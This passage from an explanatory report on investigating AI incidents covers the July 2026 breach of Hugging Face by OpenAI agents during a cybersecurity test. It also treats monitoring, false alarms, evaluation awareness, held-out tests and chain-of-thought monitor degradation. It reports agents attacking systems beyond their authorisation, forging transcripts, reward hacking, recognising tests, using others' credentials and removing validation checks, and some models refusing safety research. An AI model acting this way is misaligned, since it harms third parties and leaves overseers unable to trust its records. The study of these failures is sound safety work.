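Investigators can easily remove a hint and rerun a prompt when the model only gave an answer, but this is much harder when an agent has worked for days, used tools and changed files. They can then repeat only what somebody recorded, and most of the recording has to happen before anyone knows that something will go wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and on the same day *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the results of an outside investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research,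 an AI safety organisation.

### What each kind of monitoring can reveal

To find a cause, investigators have to compare bad sessions with good ones, so they need records of some normal sessions too. A monitor that exists only to stop harm doesn't need to keep those records.

| What engineers monitor | Causes it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine health: crashes, temperatures, error counts, checksums | Failing chips | Much silent data corruption; faults in software or weights |
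| Numbers in training: loss, gradient size, gap between engines | Large arithmetic errors, unstable training, engine mismatch | Small lasting errors; a model that is learning to cheat |
| Quality tests on the live system | Serving faults | Rare faults; tasks outside the test |
| Rates of words and actions | Habits, feedback loops, some serving faults | Anything nobody counts |
| User reports | Problems nobody thought to measure | Harm that users can't see; the cause |
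| Agents' reasoning and actions | Learned strategies, misunderstandings | Motives the model doesn't write down; altered records |

A defective chip can have normal health readings, as ByteDance's defective GPUs did for temperature and clock speed. Stress tests across the fleet find some of the defective chips that routine readings miss. Engineers also need a log of which machine handled each request or training step, so that they can connect an odd answer to a fault. OpenAI's Codex team relied on this information when it traced bad conversations to particular hardware.

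Training scores can rise while a model is learning something bad. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which looks like progress on a chart of average reward. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that relays Fortune's reporting from October 2026, reports that AI companies run tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises at once and rely on other models to watch them. People may therefore see the scores rise without seeing what the model has learned.

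Quality tests work better on a live system if they run continuously. In the earlier example, one run of a 500-question benchmark couldn't detect a drop of 0.64 points. If the benchmark runs every hour and engineers have a long record of normal scores, the drop reaches two standard errors after about 15,600 answers, or 31 hours. The more sensitive evaluations that Anthropic developed after its 2025 faults should shorten the wait, because doubling the gap in scores cuts the number of answers needed to a quarter. But frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If engineers raise an alarm whenever one hour's score is two standard errors below normal, chance alone will trigger it about once every two days.

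Counting words takes little effort, and it revealed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, but only after a researcher had suggested which words to count. Engineers can also count agents' actions, such as failed commands or attempts to reach the internet, but a single total can mislead them. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the July incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

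User reports first exposed the faults in Claude's serving systems. But an agent may harm people or organisations that don't use it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before an alarm led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved.

Reviewing agents' reasoning and actions is the most direct way to tell a misunderstanding from a strategy, as long as the reasoning stays readable, which some kinds of training can prevent. Before July, OpenAI had mainly used such reviews for its employees' coding agents and less for research work such as tests. It has since extended them to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to alert staff to concerning activity within 30 minutes. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

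OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so its ability to detect the same incident is weak evidence that it would detect the next one. The claim is also hard to judge without knowing how often the system raises false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

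The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, of which ten are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

real alarms = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000.

Only nine of about 1,009 alarms are real, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless sessions. If a full investigation takes two working days, investigating every alarm would take nine people a year. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore treats a low rate of false alarms as a precondition for model forensics, and reserves the labour-intensive work for the most suspicious incidents.

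Catching more of the bad sessions would barely help, because a monitor that caught all ten would still raise 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 109 alarms, nine of them real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine sessions in a million.

An inexpensive second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, investigators are left with about 28 cases, eight of them real, but they miss about two of the ten bad sessions instead of one. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check is a model of the same kind reading the same transcript, it may misread the same passages and remove fewer false alarms than expected.

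An alarm is much more likely to be real where bad sessions are common. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. If the total was 30,000 and each agent on the board counts as a bad session, the same monitor would raise 1,080 real alarms and about 29 false ones. It therefore makes sense to monitor high-risk tests separately and respond to their alarms more quickly. Grouping alarms from the same test also helps, because investigators can treat a thousand related alarms as one case.

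Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Singh's investigation of Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to use only one particular tool but disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but it stopped once the instructions explained what to do if the tool didn't work. Without a record of the tool's fault, investigators would have seen the model break a rule for no apparent reason.

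### What a rerun needs

To repeat an incident, and to change one thing at a time, investigators need:

- **The exact model version.** A product name isn't enough, because a company can change the weights and keep the name.
- **The full transcript.** This includes the developer's instructions and the model's reasoning, as well as every tool call and reply, with times.
- **A snapshot of the file system.** Investigators need the files as they were before the unwanted action. A copy made at the end includes everything the agent changed afterwards.
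- **The random seed.** This number determines the sequence of random draws that the sampling software uses.
- **The serving configuration.** It covers the type of chip, the software version, the numerical precision and the sampling settings, along with any filters.
- **A dated log of changes.** Routine changes belong in it too, like the load-balancing change that worsened Claude's routing fault.

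*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the transcript and file snapshots as the minimum to record. The other records needed depend on the suspected cause. To diagnose a faulty chip or a serving fault, engineers want to reproduce the calculation bit for bit, so they need the seed and the configuration. Even these may not be enough, because batch size on a busy server can change the result. An investigator who suspects a learned strategy wants many different continuations from the same point, and so varies the seed while keeping the model, files and context the same.

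### When the outside world has moved on

An exact replay is usually impossible if the agent used live services. A web page may have changed since the incident, an account may have closed, and other agents that sent messages to the original agent have finished their work. Some reruns would also be irresponsible, such as repeating an attack on Hugging Face's real systems to find out why it happened.

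Recorded replies solve part of the problem. The software can return them while the model repeats its earlier requests, but it has no recorded reply to a new request. New requests are common in counterfactual tests, which are meant to show whether the model will act differently. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could write the missing replies.

Simulated replies can show what an agent tries to do, such as whether it asks for help or looks for a way round a blocked step. They can't show whether the attempt would have worked on the real service, or how long it would have taken. They may also omit an odd error message that triggered the original behaviour. Over a long session, the replies may contradict each other, and a model that detects this may infer that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

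Investigators can check whether simulated replies alter the agent's behaviour by rerunning the incident with those replies and nothing else changed. Suppose the agent takes the unwanted action in 40% of continuations with the real service and 10% with simulated replies. The simulation then lacks something that matters, and a low rate in a later counterfactual test would be hard to interpret. If the real service is no longer available, investigators can compare the simulation only with the original incident, and they can't estimate a rate from one incident.

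### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's monitors had produced evidence weeks before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were leaving each other messages in an internal software store, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable. Responders found unauthorised changes, replaced the store and fixed the weaknesses they had identified. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the compromise of Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July.

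Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. The technical report supports that reading. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Security investigators find out how an intruder got in and close the gap. The July repairs closed the known gaps, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others.

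### The evidence the investigators had

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample helps to reconstruct an attack, but it can leave out agents that saw the board and did something else. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

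The investigators had two kinds of record, so they could check one against the other. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained a little over 90% of it, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased short stretches. Individual actions also had no recorded times, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

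The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, so they developed ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such forgeries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trial attempts, but they couldn't rule out better forgeries.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the logs and transcripts are different records. A second log that the agent can't reach, such as one kept by the network equipment, would make forgery easier to detect.

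Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI switched to a new software store on 6 July, the messages on the earlier board were no longer there. OpenAI says it preserved the old store's data, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch.

### Why did the agents attack?

The evidence is clearest about what the agents knew. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, but the quotations are explicit and point to misalignment rather than a mistake.

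The agents' purpose is less certain. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They base this largely on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, which AI systems classified by motive. The AI systems classified 97 of the agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive identified for about 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. These categories overlap, because an agent might study earlier attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

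The investigators had other reasons to be cautious about their AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analyst failed to make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

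OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions more. In Financiarul's article, the agents instead attacked to hide their cheating. The accounts are partly compatible, because many agents had already worked out answers by a forbidden method and were trying to learn how to make those answers look legitimate.

Investigators could help separate these motives by telling the agents, truthfully, that no scorer would read their transcripts. Agents that already had an answer and wanted only to deceive the scorer should then submit it and stop. The outside investigators couldn't run this test on the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is reasonable, but it left the investigators with only records of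 what the model had done, so they couldn't test how it behaved under different conditions.

The records do provide good evidence about what set the behaviour off. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Since agents probably work longer on tasks they can't solve, these two findings may partly describe the same effect.

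OpenAI looked through stored training rollouts for the origin of the behaviour. Over the training runs that contributed to the incident, cheating had become more common, and agents had increasingly searched their environments for tools they weren't meant to use. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, so a learned strategy is the most likely explanation. But the outside investigation didn't cover training, so no independent party has confirmed these findings.

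The scoring may have contributed too. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent unable to answer received the same failing score whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0 and a cheat escapes notice with probability c. Cheating then earns c on average and honesty earns nothing, so even a slim chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. With a penalty d for getting caught, the average becomes

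c − (1 − c) × d.

If c is 0.2, any penalty above 0.25 makes honesty the better choice. Knox thinks the missing penalty is probably one reason for the behaviour. But the July run was a test, so its scores can explain how the agents acquired the tendency only if their training used similar scoring.

### Who gets to see the records

METR wants investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants outsiders to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. In the July case, OpenAI set the dates, could remove non-public information from the published findings, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from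 redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still called the terms extremely restrictive, and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates transport accidents in the US.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article based on NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but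 made only 27 public. If the figures are right, anyone using public reports to estimate how often such incidents happen would have missed about two-thirds of them. The published cases may also not be typical of the rest.

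## Why are some tests held back from a system that could learn to detect them?

Published incidents are only part of the record, so developers also need tests that they can run on every new model. Testing a chip is comparatively simple because the chip doesn't adapt. A defective GPU may pass a diagnostic if its fault is rare or needs particular inputs, but a cloud operator could publish the diagnostic and run it every day without teaching the GPU anything. A language model can come to pass a test and still have the fault that the test was meant to find. This can happen in three ways:

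| Mechanism | What happens | Does keeping the test secret help? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Something in the prompt or environment reveals the test, and the model acts differently | Only partly, because a model can recognise a test it has never met |
| Training or selection | Developers use the test's results to reward rollouts or to choose between versions | Only if the developers also keep the results out of those decisions |
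| Contamination | The test, or a discussion of it, ends up in a later model's training data | Yes |

A faulty model can pass a test by recognising it, but training, selection and contamination can also produce a faulty model that passes without detecting that it is being tested.

Developers hold some tests back. They never use the results of these tests to decide how to train a system or which version to choose, so a pass remains evidence of how the system behaves.

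### What selection does to a pass

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are faulty. A test catches 90 of the faulty models and passes all the sound ones, and the developer discards those 90. The remaining 910 models all pass, so the test can't distinguish the ten faulty models from the 900 sound ones. A second, held-out test that catches half of all faulty models would still find five.

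| Stage | Sound models | Faulty models | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After discarding those that fail the first test | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| After discarding those that fail the held-out test | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |

The first test was well worth running because it cut the share of faulty models by a factor of nine. But it would be a mistake to count the pass twice, first as the reason for keeping a model and then as new evidence that the model is sound.

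Selection has this effect even on things that can't learn. For example, Lei and colleagues' faulty machines had already passed one round of screening.

The held-out test may also catch fewer than half. The first test misses the faults in the ten surviving models, and a second test built from similar prompts would probably miss them too. To estimate a test's catch rate, researchers need models with known faults, such as those in audits with planted behaviours.

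Developers often retrain a model that fails a test instead of discarding it, which can leave more faulty models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are faulty and the test catches 90 of them. If the developer discards those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are faulty, or 1.1%. If the developer instead retrains the 90 until they pass, suppose the training removes the fault in 60 and only changes how the other 30 behave on the test. All 1,000 models now pass, but 40 are faulty, or 4%.

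Chance adds to the problem. Few developers have 1,000 finished models, but they compare many checkpoints and training settings. Suppose 20 checkpoints would each misbehave on 10% of prompts, and the developer tests each on 100 prompts. The best of the 20 will typically misbehave on only about five, even though it is no better than the others and would misbehave on about 10% of new prompts.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Cancelling the release was a good use of the tests, but if OpenAI keeps training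 until a version passes them, that pass will be weaker evidence of alignment than a pass on a test not used during development.

### Learning the test instead of the task

Training a model against a test fits it to that test much more closely than using the test to choose between models does. Choosing the best of eight models conveys at most three bits of information about the test, because three yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight. Training on a million rollouts, each marked pass or fail, can convey up to a million bits.

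*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes two older examples of systems that gave correct outputs for the wrong reasons. A game-playing agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. A system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Both looked correct on data like their training data.

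A language model can learn the more general shortcut of working out what its grader (the automatic process that scores its outputs) will reward. The paper calls such a model a reward-seeker and notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about the grader without special prompting. A reward-seeker will pass a test of honesty if the grader seems to reward honesty, so a pass is little evidence of what the model will do where it expects no grader.

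### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model may notice that a setting is artificial without changing its behaviour. When Kimi K2.5 edited the email to investors described earlier, its reasoning mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it disclosed the surveillance about equally often in those runs and in the rest. Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes the behaviour that the test measures, which usually requires the model to have some idea of what the testers are looking for.

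*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the details. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it encounters during a task, and the real situations came from anonymised Codex records. The models' reasoning included statements that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

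Here all six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although people usually worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. A model that suspects an attack has a reason to ignore a warning. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly mistook planted text about Anthropic for an attack.

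These figures show only a correlation, because a model that understands the test may also be better at the task. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment, in which telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose of the test raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. So a model's guess about the purpose can change its result. It is less certain how much of the gap this explains, because the researchers could match test situations to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

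Another experiment seems at first to contradict this one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test environment that offers a tempting chance to cheat. When the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" was added to the start of the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line divided the odds of cheating by about 6.8 in the newer model and by 1.2 in the older one.

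The two results may be compatible, because the added line announces a test and also hints at its purpose by mentioning agent behaviour. The models also differ, and peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

The same post shows how a test can give misleading results when a model recognises it. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. One task isn't enough to estimate how often it cheats, but anyone who had seen only the honeypot scores would have expected a much more honest model.

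Evaluation awareness can make a model look either better or worse than it is. Infobae reports that OpenAI draws the same conclusion and finds that models recognise tests more often with each generation. Stronger models more readily notice inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response, so they may recognise a test environment that earlier models took to be real.

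### What clues give a test away?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in scenarios where each worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. It distinguishes two kinds of clue that might let a model recognise such a test. One is in the environment, such as an unrealistic file system, and the other is in the task, such as a suspiciously convenient chance to sabotage safety research.

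To tell these apart, the researchers took summaries of real, anonymous tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code and ran them in the simulated environment. The models couldn't reliably distinguish records of these runs from records of the real sessions, which suggests that the environment no longer revealed the test. They could still distinguish the alignment tests from harmless real work, so the remaining clue was the task itself. However, the models were asked directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily consider the possibility while working.

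AISI found no sabotage by any of the three models, although Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with certain safety research. A model that rarely sabotages research could still pass such a test, because it may not do so in the runs that researchers observe, just as a faulty chip can pass a replay. More runs could catch it, but they wouldn't help if a model sabotages research only when it is confident of success, and AISI says its method might miss this behaviour.

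OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability to recognise tests in Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts in an automated audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge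 then scored it.

cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts where it treats the situation as a test and in 6% of the others. With 43% of transcripts in the first group, the audit as a whole gives

0.43 × 2% + 0.57 × 6% ≈ 4.3%.

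In real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, the rate would be closer to 6%. If the model misbehaved in 4.3% of both groups, the audit would report the same 43% and the same overall rate, but awareness would make no difference.

A counterfactual test would measure the effect by running each scenario with and without the clue that it is a test. Comparing the two groups of transcripts isn't enough, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also offer the strongest incentives to misbehave.

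Developers wouldn't need to hold tests back from a model that behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic asks for this consistency, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, in its published constitution for Claude. But to find out whether a model has it, developers still need some situations that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

### Should training use what monitors find?

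A monitor that reads chains of thought is also a test, and training can make it useless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning works far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning makes models easier to monitor. But this depends on models writing down what they intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

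Suppose that in 100 rollouts a model is honest in 80, cheats and mentions it in 18, and cheats without mentioning it in two. A monitor flags the 18, and the developer removes them from training. Two of the remaining 82 are cheats, so after training on them the model might cheat about 2.4% of the time instead of 20%. But the monitor can't detect the cheating that remains, so it now reports none.

The remaining cheating may also grow. If honest attempts succeed half the time and unmentioned cheating always succeeds, each round of training could double the odds of cheating, as in the simple model of habits described earlier. Starting at 2 to 80, the odds would reach 64 to 80 after five rounds. The model would then cheat in 44% of rollouts, and the monitor would still report none. Leaving the flagged rollouts out of training is enough to cause this, even if the developer never punishes any.

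OpenAI responded to this risk in September 2026 with guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. (A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power.) According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, the guidelines advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader that sees only the result can't reward a model for leaving things out of its reasoning.

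This protection is incomplete. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training that makes answers look innocent might affect the reasoning too. An OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* warns more generally that misalignment may become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms.

There is also a strong argument for acting on what a monitor finds, because ignoring it leaves a known fault in place, and training may even strengthen that fault. OpenAI's review of the July 2026 incident found that some of the agents' earlier cheating had earned rewards. A company that knew about that cheating and kept rewarding it only to keep its monitor accurate would be making the model worse.

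Developers can use the monitor's signal without training directly on it, by finding flawed tasks and repairing them. In the training exercise where an agent copied a software library that it was supposed to recreate, they could block access to the original. Copying would then earn nothing, whether or not the model mentioned it. OpenAI's guidelines similarly recommend cleaning up training data, avoiding rewards for cheating and adjusting graders to penalise it. However, repairs take longer than an automatic penalty, and somebody has to find the flaw in each task.

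The Indian Express reports another of the guidelines, that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. A threshold makes sense if crossing it starts an investigation, but the measurement can easily become a target. If a team keeps adjusting the training until the measured rate falls below the threshold, the model may recognise tests just as often but no longer mention them. A second measure of awareness, which the team doesn't use for these adjustments, would help reveal this.

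The same concern applies to monitoring agents as they work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which activation probes, AI reviewers and investigating agents pass suspicious cases to people. It treats the need to avoid giving the monitored agents an incentive to evade detection as a separate problem.

### When a test appears on the web

Publishing a test helps other researchers repeat it and find errors. OpenAI released many of its tests of chain-of-thought monitoring, with the code, so that other developers could report comparable results. But a published test, like anything on the public web, can end up in pre-training data.

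For a test with fixed answers, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions, and its training data included 100 of a test's 500 questions with their answers. If it has memorised those, it gets

100 + 0.6 × 400 = 340

right, or 68%. The extra eight points come from memory. A fresh set of questions of the same difficulty would reveal the gap.

A published description of a behavioural test can help a model pass, even though the test has no answer key to memorise. The description may reveal what the testers look for, which scenarios they use and which response they consider good. News articles and forum discussions can spread this information even if nobody publishes the test files. A later model trained on this material might then recognise the scenario. It might also learn the bad behaviour from accounts of other models that showed it.

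One precaution is to put a marker, often called a canary string, in every file of a test. The marker is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers who build training data can search for it and discard any document that contains it. They can also test a trained model by giving it the first half of the marker. If the marker has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the chance of guessing the other half is about one in 10^19, so a model that completes it correctly has almost certainly trained on a document containing it.

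A model's failure to complete the marker is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the document, because a model can learn from a document without memorising it word for word. Markers also depend on cooperation. Someone may copy a test without its marker, translate it or describe it in their own words, and a developer may not filter out marked documents. Holding back some questions protects them better, although a developer can still see any questions sent to a model through its servers.

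### Learning from real use

Tests built from real tasks, such as AISI's simulated environment, are harder to recognise because fewer of their details are invented. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulations of deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Even when a test starts from real conversations, inconsistent replies from simulated tools can still reveal that it is a test, Infobae reports.

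Passive observation avoids this difficulty because there is no test to recognise. Investigators watch what a system does in ordinary work and change nothing, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Infobae recounts an earlier internal case that would also have been hard to anticipate. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and it turned off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them.

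Internal use was good evidence because nobody had trained the model to do well on those particular situations. Once the failures it revealed become regular tests, developers will use them to improve later models, and a pass will gradually become weaker evidence. Held-out tests lose value in the same way. If one reveals a fault and the developer retrains the model until it passes, confirming the repair requires a different test. A developer therefore needs a supply of new tests and has to decide when each is worth using.

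Observation is slow at finding rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions, investigators need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and their monitor must detect it among the false alarms. A test can create the dangerous situation without exposing anyone to harm. Investigators who only observe also can't change one thing at a time, so they may learn that a behaviour occurs without learning what causes it.

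Hsu and Arnesen's models sometimes mentioned being evaluated even while doing real work. Knowing about monitoring can also change behaviour. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. How often the models followed the rule depended on whether a cue indicated that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. Observers can avoid adding such a cue by not mentioning the monitoring, but a model may still expect to be watched.

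In adversarial audits, AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in their way and fabricated records without telling the user. These audits can show that a failure is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens, because the auditors look where it is most likely.

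### Who can check a secret test?

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but also prevents outsiders from judging whether it is any good. A company could report that a model passed a held-out test when the test was too easy, or when the company had used it to choose the model. Tests built from real use are especially hard to share. OpenAI left some of its monitoring tests out of the public release because they relied on private or restricted data.

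A developer can make some of its claims easier to verify without revealing the test. Before training begins, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the test files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Once the test is no longer in use, the developer can release the files so that anyone can check them against the hash. A match proves that the test existed before training and hasn't changed since, but not that the developer kept the results out of its training decisions.

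That requires outsiders to have access to the company's work. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo will send a team of six for four months. One of the claims it will assess is that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, which is directly relevant to how OpenAI uses its monitors.

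The terms of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo limit what the public will learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of reviewers but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

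## In what order should the possible causes be tested?

When a model misbehaves, outside reviewers and the company's own engineers both have little time and many possible tests, which can take anywhere from minutes to weeks.

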